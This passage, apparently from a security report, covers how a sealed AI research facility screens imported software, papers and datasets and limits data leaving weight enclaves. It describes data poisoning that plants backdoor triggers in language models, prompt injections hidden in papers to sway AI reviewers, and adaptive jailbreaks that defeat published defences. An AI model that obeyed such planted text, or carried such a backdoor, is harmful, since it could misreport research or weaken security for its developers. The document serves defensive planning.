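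With the last arrangement, the 300-byte description would take about three months to leave, and by then it might be worth much less. Broad copying with a small weekly allowance is therefore the strongest choice for a lab that wants to protect its methods. The extra inbound data is easy to transfer, although someone still has to screen it.

The lab can also limit who sees the list. If staff keep a full copy of PyPI on a connected server just outside the boundary, they can fill most requests from that copy without revealing them to the public registry. To see them, an attacker would have to break into the outside server or recruit someone who runs it. A state could probably do either, so the lab should still set its weekly allowance as if a rival will read every request.

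## Screening what comes in

One-way hardware and the Bell–LaPadula rules keep secrets in, but both let harmful files through. MITRE published rules to address this problem a few years after Bell and LaPadula's work. A facility that runs on public software can't follow MITRE's rules strictly, so it has to screen what it brings in.

### The Biba model

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) is about sabotage, meaning changes that make a system behave in ways its creators didn't intend. It gives every program and file an integrity level. A file's level reflects how much damage tampering with it could do, and a program's level reflects how far its user can be trusted. The strictest version is now known as the Biba model, after its author, Kenneth Biba. If I stands for integrity level, it has two main conditions:

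- A program may read a file only if I(file) ≥ I(program).
- A program may write to a file only if I(program) ≥ I(file).

These are the Bell–LaPadula conditions with the inequalities reversed. A program's level can be no higher than that of any file it reads, and a file's level can be no higher than that of any program that writes it. The level therefore stays the same or falls each time data passes through a program, so nothing from an untrusted file can reach a trusted one, however many programs it passes through.

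Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, so under the Biba model PyPI belongs at the lowest integrity level. The facility's agents and training code belong at a high level, so they may not read anything from PyPI. The Bell–LaPadula model forbids them to send anything out. A facility that followed both models would exchange nothing with the outside world, and its staff would have to write all their own software. MITRE acknowledges that Biba's strict policy makes many files unreadable.

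The same report describes two looser policies. The *ring policy* lets a program read anything but forbids it to change more trusted files, and the program has to check for itself whatever it reads. The *low-water mark policy* lowers a program to the level of any untrusted file it reads, after which it can no longer change anything more trusted. MITRE calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by starting again. AI experiments are easy to restart, so staff can treat a container as untrusted once an agent installs an unfamiliar package in it, and delete it when the experiment ends.

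The SL5 draft mixes these approaches. In the weight enclave, Thiergart and colleagues allow only code that has passed testing and been signed, and they ban interactive coding. In the rest of the sealed research network, agents may run code that nobody has fully reviewed, but only in confined environments with few privileges. Both arrangements depend on someone deciding what to trust. MITRE notes that the strict policy protects a system only if people have assigned the integrity levels properly.

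### How attackers have crossed air gaps

In 2008 malicious software got into the US military's classified networks. *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) traces it to an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. At a Council on Foreign Relations event he added that the drive was being used to transfer data from unclassified to classified networks, and that the Pentagon hadn't believed its classified networks could be penetrated. A sealed research facility would have to make similar inbound transfers every week.

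Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that the first sign of the infection was a program deep inside the classified network trying to send a signal to its creator. It is unclear whether any secrets got out. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, quotes an officer who worked on the clean-up and didn't know, and notes that the classified networks had very limited connections to the public internet. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some of the people who fought the infection doubted that. The program was a variant of one that a security company had rated a very low risk, yet removing it took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month.

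Stuxnet, which researchers found in 2010, also travelled on USB drives. Most of the infected computers were in Iran, and its makers built it to attack one particular industrial control system, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*. Stuxnet is widely credited with wrecking about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It is the clearest warning for a sealed facility because its main purpose was to break equipment, which it could do without sending any data out.

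The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of attack tools aimed at air-gapped networks. All were designed for espionage and used USB drives to move data across the gap, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. About half could only send information out, while the others could also receive commands. ESET found no confirmed attack that used the more exotic channels researchers have demonstrated, such as signals that leak from equipment.

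That record is probably incomplete, because several of the toolsets operated for years before anyone exposed them and security companies get no automatic reports from offline computers. All 17 targeted Windows, whereas AI clusters mostly run Linux, but a more recent case means this difference provides little reassurance.

Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* describes an intrusion that the security company Sygnia reported in June 2026. A Chinese espionage group had reached Linux machines on a network without internet access, and the oldest traces dated from 2016. It got in through a chain of internal servers, so the network had an indirect path to the outside and wasn't strictly air-gapped. The attackers could run commands inside and collected the passwords of people who logged in.

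Other recent attackers have relied on USB drives. The group GoldenJackal stole sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, which cites ESET. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* describes a campaign, discovered by researchers in December 2025, whose tools use removable drives to carry commands to isolated machines and bring stolen files back.

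In the USB thefts, the stolen data got out on a drive that somebody later plugged into a connected computer. A facility that never lets a disk out, or that uses only an inward link, blocks that route, but the harmful program can still get in and run.

### Attacks through public software

A state may be able to get a program into a sealed facility by hiding it in public software, which the facility's own staff will carry in every week.

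XZ Utils is a small open-source compression tool found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust, then released two versions with a backdoor that would have let anyone holding a particular key run commands on affected machines over the internet. The first infected version had been public for 34 days when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

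In September 2025 a self-copying program, or worm, spread through npm. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 affected packages. Researchers at the software company GitLab found that a new version, which appeared in November, would destroy the user's files if it lost contact with the services it used to spread and to send out stolen data. It could reach neither service from a sealed network, so the air gap itself might trigger the damage.

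An attack in March 2026 targeted software closer to AI research. Attackers uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library for calling language models, to PyPI. The infected versions collected passwords and keys, and PyPI blocked them within hours. LiteLLM's developers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project was running on its own code. Screening tools are also outside software, so they need the same checks as any other package.

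A full air gap would have prevented the theft in all three cases. Nobody outside could have connected to the XZ backdoor, and the stolen npm and LiteLLM credentials could not have been sent out. But code that can do damage without contacting the outside works just as well behind an air gap. A harmful package might delete saved models, which staff would notice quickly. It might also lower the scores of one family of training methods by a percent or two, and agents would then abandon a good idea with no sign that anything was wrong. Repeating the most important experiments with a different set of libraries would catch some sabotage of this kind.

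### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means planting examples in training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. The planted examples can give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest public experiment on data poisoning up to then. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the trigger, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

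If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is roughly constant, large models are easier targets than small ones, because those documents are harder to find in a larger training set. In Common Crawl's August release, for example, 250 pages would be about one in every 8.6 million. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

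This also limits how much filtering can achieve. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned pages, the attacker needs to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. At 99%, the attacker needs 25,000, which is only about one page in 86,000 of that month's crawl. A better filter makes the attack more expensive and more likely to attract attention, but a state could afford 25,000 web pages.

The experiment made the attacker's task easy in some ways. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough to make a frontier model write subtly faulty code. Later training on clean examples might also weaken a backdoor, though developers can't count on that. In an Anthropic experiment from January 2024, backdoors that researchers had trained into models survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models.

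Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can alter their contents by buying expired domain names that the lists still point to. In 2023 a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that $60 would have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. If the dataset's publisher records a hash for each item, staff can detect altered items when they download them. Older copies of the web may also be safer, because few people had a reason to poison language models before 2023.

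### Text that misleads AI readers

A document can also affect a model that only reads it. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an AI agent will follow them as if they came from its user.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 arXiv papers, from 14 academic institutions, contained instructions telling AI reviewers to judge them favourably. Some authors had hidden the instructions in white or tiny type. A facility that copied all of arXiv would have brought in all 17 papers. A hostile state could hide instructions in the same way to make research agents misreport results or weaken security code. The SL5 draft lists sabotaged research and compromised security work among the possible consequences.

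Detecting these attacks is difficult when the attacker can keep trying. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The reported success rates of attacks on most of these defences had been near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Those results are a year old, and newer defences may do better.

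An air gap makes this kind of adaptation harder. The team could see whether each attempt had worked and adjust the next one, but an attacker who plants text in a paper gets no feedback from a sealed facility. The attacker can still practise on public models and commercial detectors, so it makes sense for the facility to build at least some of its own detectors and keep quiet about how they work.

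### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues require screening for any outside data that an AI model might take in, including training sets, evaluation data, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. All of it stays in the staging area until automated detectors have checked it for poisoning, jailbreaks and other hostile content. Staff quarantine whatever fails. They should set stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data and infrastructure code.

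People then review the quarantined material, including files that the detectors couldn't process or clearly classify. They may check all of it or, if there is too much, a sample large enough to show whether the detectors are working. Material that passes the detectors can enter without anyone seeing it, so an attack that evades them will usually get in. Also checking a small random sample of the accepted files would give staff a chance to find what the detectors miss.

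The amount of human work depends heavily on what staff are screening. PyPI gets about 75,000 new files a week. If the detectors flagged 1% of them and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, enough to occupy six to seven full-time staff. At the same rate, one month of Common Crawl would produce 21 million flagged pages, far too many to read. But web pages are easy to replace, and a training run loses almost nothing if staff discard every flagged page and check only a sample. Discarding a flagged package could stop an experiment, so reviewers should spend most of their time on packages.

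Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem and write that "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They ask developers to fund research into better detection, but are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. They also leave open how to test and certify a detector. The draft's screening would therefore stop careless attacks by the states that SL5 is meant to withstand, and make careful ones harder.

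### A screening sequence

The draft leaves the choice of checks to each organisation. Four of them complement each other well, because an attack that gets past one may fail at another. They take a different form for each kind of material:

| Check | Packages | Papers | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold new releases for a week or more | Hold only until the next delivery | Accept fixed versions, not live feeds |
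| Rebuild | Compile from the public source code | Keep only the text a human reader would see | Repeat the filtering from the original data |
| Trial run | Install and test on a disposable machine | Open on a disposable machine | Train a small model |
| Separate model | Read what changed since the last version | Look for instructions aimed at AI | Read a sample and the flagged items |

A delay gives other people time to discover an attack. Security companies inspect new packages continuously, and they caught both the npm worm and the LiteLLM attack well within a week. A seven-day hold in the staging area would have kept both out, provided staff checked the registry's removals just before the transfer. Waiting doesn't help against a package that activates only on the facility's own machines, since it would look harmless to everyone else.

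Rebuilding a package from its published source code tests whether the precompiled file contains anything the source doesn't. In the XZ attack, part of the code that switched on the backdoor was in the release archive but missing from the project's public repository, so building from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Rebuilding takes computing time and sometimes fails, so staff would probably reserve it for the few thousand most-used packages and everything bound for the weight enclave. Staff can't rebuild closed software, such as some of Nvidia's libraries, so they have to rely on the vendor's signature.

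For a paper, the equivalent of rebuilding is to convert it to plain text and compare that text with an image of the printed page. White type on a white background appears in the text but not in the image, so the comparison exposes it. Staff should do the same with arXiv source files, which can also contain authors' comments that don't appear on the page.

In a trial run, staff install the package on a disposable machine in the staging area, with fake passwords and a fake internet connection. A package that reads the passwords or tries to contact an unknown server fails the test. An attacker can respond by making the package wait a month before it does anything. Setting the machine's clock forward exposes some delayed attacks, but no test can cover every condition that might trigger one.

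Trial runs are even less effective at screening training data. Staff could train a small model on each new batch, and the 2025 poisoning experiment suggests that a small model would pick up the same backdoor as a large one. But the backdoor stays hidden unless a test includes the trigger phrase, which only the attacker knows. Trial runs are better at revealing crude damage, such as a sudden drop in test scores.

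An AI model can read far more than human reviewers can. Assuming 25,000 tokens per paper, a week of computer science papers comes to about 86 million tokens, less than half of what one agent used on an average task in the benchmark by Cole and colleagues. A month of web text runs to more than a trillion tokens, so smaller classifiers that use less compute have to screen most of it.

Attackers may also target the reviewing model. The SL5 draft mentions inputs designed to compromise AI systems that review code. The reviewer should therefore be separate from the research agents, have no tools or access to the internal network, and output only verdicts from a fixed set. At worst, an injected instruction could then get one bad file accepted. An open-weight model suits this role because frontier weights should not be kept in a room where untrusted files are handled. Using two models from different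 developers would also help, since text written to fool one may not fool the other.

### How long to wait

A longer quarantine catches more attacks but delays security fixes. If deliveries go in every Saturday and each release must be at least a week old, software reaches the agents 7 to 14 days after publication, even when it fixes a dangerous flaw.

For most packages, that is a good trade, because outsiders can't reach flawed software across an air gap. Updates to the weight enclave can wait longer because its software seldom needs to change. A two-month quarantine there would have been longer than the 34 days the XZ backdoor went unnoticed.

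Some flaws remain urgent because an attacker can exploit them through a file that staff bring in. If the program that converts PDFs has a flaw, a malicious paper could take over the machine that opens it. The same goes for software that unpacks archives, decodes images or loads model weights. Fixes for these programs should go first to the staging area, where machines open every incoming file, and then to the machines inside within a day or two.

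If urgent fixes can skip the quarantine, an attacker can get a malicious release through by labelling it as one. Staff can require every fast-tracked fix to match an entry in an independent vulnerability list, and have a person read the changed lines. Better still, they can often copy just those lines into the older version they already trust, as Linux distributions regularly do. This avoids accepting the rest of a new release that nobody has had time to examine.

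### When something gets through

Some harmful material will probably pass every check, so the facility needs to be able to trace it afterwards. In 1977 MITRE described an audit policy in which the computer blocks nothing but keeps a "corruption level" for each file, which records the least trustworthy material that could have influenced it. A modern version would list the packages and datasets used for every experiment and trained model. If PyPI later withdrew a package, staff could find every result that depended on it and rerun those experiments.

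Cleaning up also requires software that staff know is good. In the intrusion that Sygnia reported, the attackers had replaced parts of the Linux login system, and the responders couldn't download clean packages because the network had no internet access. A mistake in replacing those parts could have locked the administrators out of their machines. According to Centrum.cz, the responders built a laboratory copy of the whole infrastructure and tested each step there first. A research facility with an offline mirror already has most of what it would need, as long as it keeps old, verified versions on storage that nobody inside can overwrite.

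## Where the experiments run

Staff can carry packages and papers into a sealed facility as files, but not computing power. Experiments run on physical machines, which are either inside the facility or reached over a network connection.

A developer can truck accelerators in, and once installed, the accelerators require little from outside except electricity, cooling and spare parts. But AI research uses so many accelerators that a developer may be tempted to air-gap only the machines holding the frontier weights and run the experiments elsewhere.

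### One experiment in three layouts

In the earlier arithmetic experiment, an agent compares a model trained on sorted examples with one trained on shuffled examples. If both models have 1.8 billion weights and train on 27 billion tokens, the scale at which Hugging Face tested its FineWeb filters, each run takes about 200 hours on one Nvidia H100 accelerator, or a little over three hours on 64 of them.

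The training text takes up about 75 GB, and the two finished models take up 7.2 GB together. We assume the agent's code and instructions take up 100 kB, and the scores and logs 10 MB.

The developer could put everything in one sealed building. It could instead keep the frontier weights in a weight enclave and run the experiment elsewhere in a larger sealed research network. Or it could seal only the enclave and send the experiment to an ordinary cluster with an internet connection.

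| Traffic | One sealed building | Enclave inside a sealed network | Sealed enclave, connected cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions, 100 kB | Stay in the building | Leave the enclave but stay behind the air gap | Leave the air gap |
| Training text, 75 GB | Comes from internal storage | Comes from the sealed network's storage | Comes from the internet, or from inside if it is private |
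| Trained models, 7.2 GB | Stay in the building | Stay in the sealed network | Stay on a machine that outsiders may reach |
| Scores and logs, 10 MB | Stay in the building | Enter the enclave | Enter the enclave from outside, so need screening |
| Does the air gap survive? | Yes | Yes | Not with a live link |

Running everything in one building is the easiest option to guard, because none of this traffic crosses a boundary. But the agent's untested code then runs on the same network as the frontier weights. A harmful package that got past screening might copy the weights to an ordinary research machine, where a bribed employee could take them more easily. The site also needs enough electricity for all the developer's research.

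With an enclave inside a sealed network, the agent's model runs in the enclave and its code goes to a research machine that has no copy of the frontier weights. A harmful package on that machine can ruin the experiment, but there are no frontier weights there to steal. The air gap surrounds both the enclave and the research machine, so it also protects the methods described in the code. The drawback is heavy traffic across the enclave's boundary, which has to let the agent's work out while keeping the weights in.

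Sending experiments to a connected cluster protects the weights much better than the methods. At 100 kB of code per experiment, 1,000 experiments a day would send out 100 MB. If hardware limited outbound traffic to that daily amount, a terabyte of weights would take 27 years to leave. But the code for a single experiment contains the whole method, and the strictest request list in the earlier comparison would need 39 years to carry that much information.

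The developer could replace the live link with disks, which would preserve the air gap around the enclave in the strict sense. But the methods would still leave the enclave, and every experiment would have to wait for a courier. An attacker who controlled the connected cluster could also falsify the scores, which no file scanner would detect. Rerunning a sample of experiments inside the enclave would catch some of the falsified scores.

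A connected cluster is reasonable for work that doesn't need to be kept secret, such as reproducing a published result or testing simulated websites on a public model. It doesn't meet the SL5 draft's requirements for protected research, which ban external connections to the network where that research takes place.

### The SL5 draft's weight enclaves

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues places weight enclaves inside an air-gapped network. Training, inference (running a finished model), fine-tuning and studies of a model's internal workings take place in these enclaves whenever they involve a *covered model*, meaning one whose capabilities pass a threshold set by the developer. Experiments that covered models write and launch run outside the enclaves but inside the air-gapped network, on confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Less risky models also run outside the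 enclaves.

The two small models in the arithmetic experiment would therefore train outside an enclave, but a larger experiment might produce a model that passes the threshold. The developer would have to predict this and start the run in an enclave, since otherwise the weights of a covered model would be created on a less protected machine.

Research on the frontier model itself is slower under these rules. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying ways to fine-tune an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 were a covered model, that work would belong in an enclave, where every new training script would have to pass testing and be signed before it ran.

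The developer could save time by approving one general training program and letting agents change only its data and settings. The developer would then have to show that no sequence of permitted operations could copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current systems have no way to prevent attacks that combine individually authorised steps.

Enclaves also need better chips. The draft requires accelerators that encrypt the data passing between them and keep the server that controls them from reading sensitive memory. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, part of this protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Such features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. These chip requirements apply only to accelerators in enclaves, so a developer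 could start by running sealed experiments on chips it can already buy.

The building rules apply to the whole sealed network, including a data centre that runs only small experiments. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and shielding must stop radio signals from escaping. The draft prohibits windows unless safety codes require them, and it bans wireless devices. Two people with the highest clearance must always be present, and anyone without it needs an escort.

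### A cap on what leaves the enclave

Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is R bytes a second, stealing them over the network takes at least S/R seconds, whether or not anyone notices the theft. The draft leaves the value of R to each developer.

A large team of agents makes the choice difficult. Suppose 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August, each use a model in the enclave to write 20 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the enclave has to release 2.4 MB a second, or 207 GB a day. A connection with that capacity could also carry out a terabyte of weights in under five days.

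Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less. The enclave could remove the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It could also send out only high-level plans, for less capable models in the wider sealed network to carry out. The table assumes that reasoning makes up 90% of the agents' output, and that a plan is 4 kB long and each agent sends one an hour:

| What leaves the enclave | Daily volume | Shortest time to steal 1 TB |
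|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents write | 207 GB | 5 days |
| Their output without the reasoning | 21 GB | 48 days |
| Hourly plans | 2.9 GB | 11 months |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance, which would leave no room for the agents' work and make the theft obvious. A thief who used a tenth of it would need 48 days in the first case and more than nine years in the last, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Storing the weights less precisely would shorten all these times, often with little damage to the model.

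Sending only plans has a drawback for research, because weaker models would have to do nearly everything else. OpenAI found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, so the plans would be small. Whether sending only plans is worthwhile depends on how much better the frontier model is at coding and fixing failed runs. A developer could measure the difference before building the enclave by having a weaker model carry out the frontier model's plans on an existing cluster.

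The cap protects the weights only if they are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't. Research methods are small enough to fit under any practical cap, so protecting them depends on the air gap around the wider network.

### Links between sites

The wider sealed network can include several data centres and offices; Thiergart and colleagues give the example of an office in San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data. Each must contain cryptographic hardware validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Government agencies and their contractors can also get devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard.

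Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in series. A spy can record encrypted traffic on a long cable without entering either building, and an encryption device with a hidden flaw may look normal to its owner. Unless the devices send a constant stream, the spy can also guess from the amount and timing of the traffic when a large experiment is running.

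Enclaves have stricter rules. Each must fit in a single facility, and no network link may connect one enclave directly to another. Any transfer too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. The draft doesn't settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Traffic leaving an enclave's secure area also needs physical protection, such as a hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. The draft describes this protection as suited to nearby connections, so it is unclear how an office in another city would use a model running in the enclave.

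The rules on enclaves make it very hard to train one frontier model across several sites, which a developer might want to do when no single site has enough electricity. During training, the machines repeatedly exchange *gradients*, the calculated adjustments to the weights. A full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights is 2 TB, at two bytes per weight. The sites might exchange a set every ten seconds, but a single exchange would take almost ten days under a cap of 2.4 MB a second.

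A courier could carry 2 TB on one disk but might manage only one exchange a day. Training methods designed to reduce communication still need far more frequent exchanges. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, which trained small language models on separate groups of machines that exchanged updates every 500 steps. At ten seconds a step, that is about 17 exchanges a day.

Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative alternative, *reinforcement learning* with a daily exchange by physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. The sites could spend most of the day generating attempts separately, but their copies of the model would diverge between deliveries, and some attempts would come from out-of-date versions. According to the draft, if long-distance links can't be secured, the rule on physical media could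 constrain or prevent training across sites.

Small experiments are much easier to spread across sites. Each run in the arithmetic example fits on 64 accelerators at one site. If every site keeps its own copy of the datasets and software mirror, only the code, scores and logs, about 10 MB in all, have to cross the link. A developer could put its frontier training run at the site with the most power and divide the experiments among the others. If the links proved too risky even for this traffic, staff could carry batches of experiments between sites on disks.

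### How much compute goes to experiments

No developer publishes a full breakdown of its compute, so planners have to estimate the size of each part of a sealed network. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, compared with nearly $2 billion on inference. It started from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the figure.

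Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The final runs came to roughly a tenth of the research and development total. That leaves about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending for experiments, generating training data, and training models it never released. The press reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year.

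Denain and Wu (2026) updated this work for Epoch in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, after two Chinese developers published their accounts. Final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments leave accelerators idle more often than final runs do, for instance while researchers look for a fault, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending.

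Newer figures also show Anthropic spending more on compute for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of an $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Neither source separates experiments from training. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extended its estimates of research, training and inference compute to five leading developers.

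Automation may change how developers divide their compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading developer will use 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5% to 10% to run the AI researchers themselves. Generating training data takes another 20%, and training runs and customer service take about 20% each.

If a covered model generates the data and the training runs produce covered models, enclaves would need 45% to 50% of the company's compute. Experiments would need another 35%, and some of them would also belong in an enclave because they study the frontier model. On this forecast, more than half of the sealed compute would be in enclaves, under the strictest rules. The forecast is a guess, but it suggests that developers shouldn't plan an enclave as a small addition to a large research cluster.

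Dividing compute this way also wastes some of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs all its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". In a shared pool, accelerators that customers don't need at night can run experiments. Experiments on a sealed network can't use them, because moving a machine between serving customers and protected research would require new security checks each time. The developer has to buy spare capacity for both or accept longer queues.

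Ownership is another obstacle, because a tenant can't easily rebuild a landlord's data centre with shielded walls. Epoch notes that OpenAI owned little AI compute in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion of its $19.18 billion research and development spending, according to TechSpot. A developer that builds its own sites can include the shielded walls in the design. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, disclosed plans to set up its own data centres.

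### The size of classified supercomputers

Governments already run large computers on classified networks. The largest publicly known is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which has a peak speed of 2.79 quintillion calculations a second (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory described it as the world's most powerful supercomputer when it was unveiled in November 2024.

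The El Capitan supercomputer draws about 30 MW. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, designed it for about 1.2 GW, or 40 times as much. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's total compute at about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money*. If two-thirds of that went to research and training, a sealed network for all of that work would need roughly 1.3 GW, about 42 times El Capitan's draw.

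A government would struggle to lend a developer that much compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Two-thirds of that would be about 7% to 10% of the world total.

The gap between El Capitan and the AI clusters of 2024 is much smaller. El Capitan has more than 44,000 AMD accelerators, each about as fast on paper as an H100 at the arithmetic used in AI training. That is within Epoch's range for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. A classified network can therefore hold a machine about as large as the one that trained a leading model of two years earlier, although AI developers have kept building since then.

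Even El Capitan, a 30 MW machine, took years of preparation. NNSA, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, had to upgrade the electrical and mechanical systems of Livermore's computing centre before the building could power it. A developer that wants a sealed site by 2028 or 2029 has to arrange its power supply well before it knows which chips it will install.

### What has run on classified networks

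Officials at Livermore planned to move El Capitan to the classified network in mid-March 2025, according to *Wrap up* (Salem, 2024). *El Capitan System Readiness* (Bertsch and LeGendre, 2025) describes the laboratory's formal milestone for certifying that the machine was ready. NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) confirms that the move took place in fiscal year 2025. El Capitan's main work there is simulating nuclear weapons in three dimensions, so it is a precedent for the scale of the hardware but not for AI research.

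Some government sites already share classified computing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is the primary data centre for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a centralised classified computing environment for organisations that design and build nuclear weapons. This resembles the wider sealed network in the SL5 draft, but the government can use NSA-certified encryption devices, which a company without government contracts can't buy.

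Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is the closest precedent for keeping frontier weights on an isolated machine. Scientists used it for open science in its first year, before Los Alamos moved it to a classified network in 2025. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's leading models, was running on Venado's own accelerators. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine.

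Venado shows that a developer can supply a frontier model to a classified network for staff to use without contacting the developer's servers. Los Alamos describes scientific uses, such as studying how plutonium ages. These involve only inference, and o3 was not running experiments on how to train AI models.

More companies have since joined through agreements with the US military. In 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which holds information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

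These agreements are also mainly evidence of models being used for inference. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes deploying AI systems in classified environments. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google's deal includes API access, which suggests that the military sends questions to a finished model. Many details of that deal remain unclear.

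In March 2026 the Department of War was planning to let companies train models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review. The training would use a copy of the model in an accredited data centre. Company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department intended to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

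Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the military had begun using frontier models tuned for its own needs. Tuning involves some further training, but that could have happened on an ordinary network before delivery. Even if it happened on a classified network, adapting a finished model for military users is a much narrower task than automated AI research.

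A developer could test that kind of research on a sealed cluster far smaller than El Capitan. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100, which is enough for about 150 of the arithmetic experiments a day. Before committing a gigawatt site to the same design, the developer could have agents work on public models in a private cluster of Venado's size and measure how often they stop for a missing file or a signature.

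## The connections and delays that remain

Research teams now depend on some live connections that an offline mirror can't replace. They use other companies' AI services, rent accelerators, get remote support from vendors, work from home on laptops, and send finished work outside. A sealed facility needs a substitute for each of these, and it will still face delays that a well-stocked mirror doesn't prevent.

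### Substitutes for live services

Agents often rely on a model hosted by another company to grade free-form answers. A frontier developer can use its own model instead, but this takes up accelerators that could have run experiments. Closely related models may overlook the same mistakes, so it makes sense to copy in open-weight models from other developers to check the grades. Coding assistants also need to run locally, which RAND requires at the fourth of its five levels for protecting research methods.

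Comparing a new model with a rival's hosted model requires answers from the rival's servers, but the air-gapped site does not need to connect to them. Staff in an ordinary connected office can put public test questions to the rival's model and bring the answers into the site as files. They should not use private test questions, because the rival could store them and train on them.

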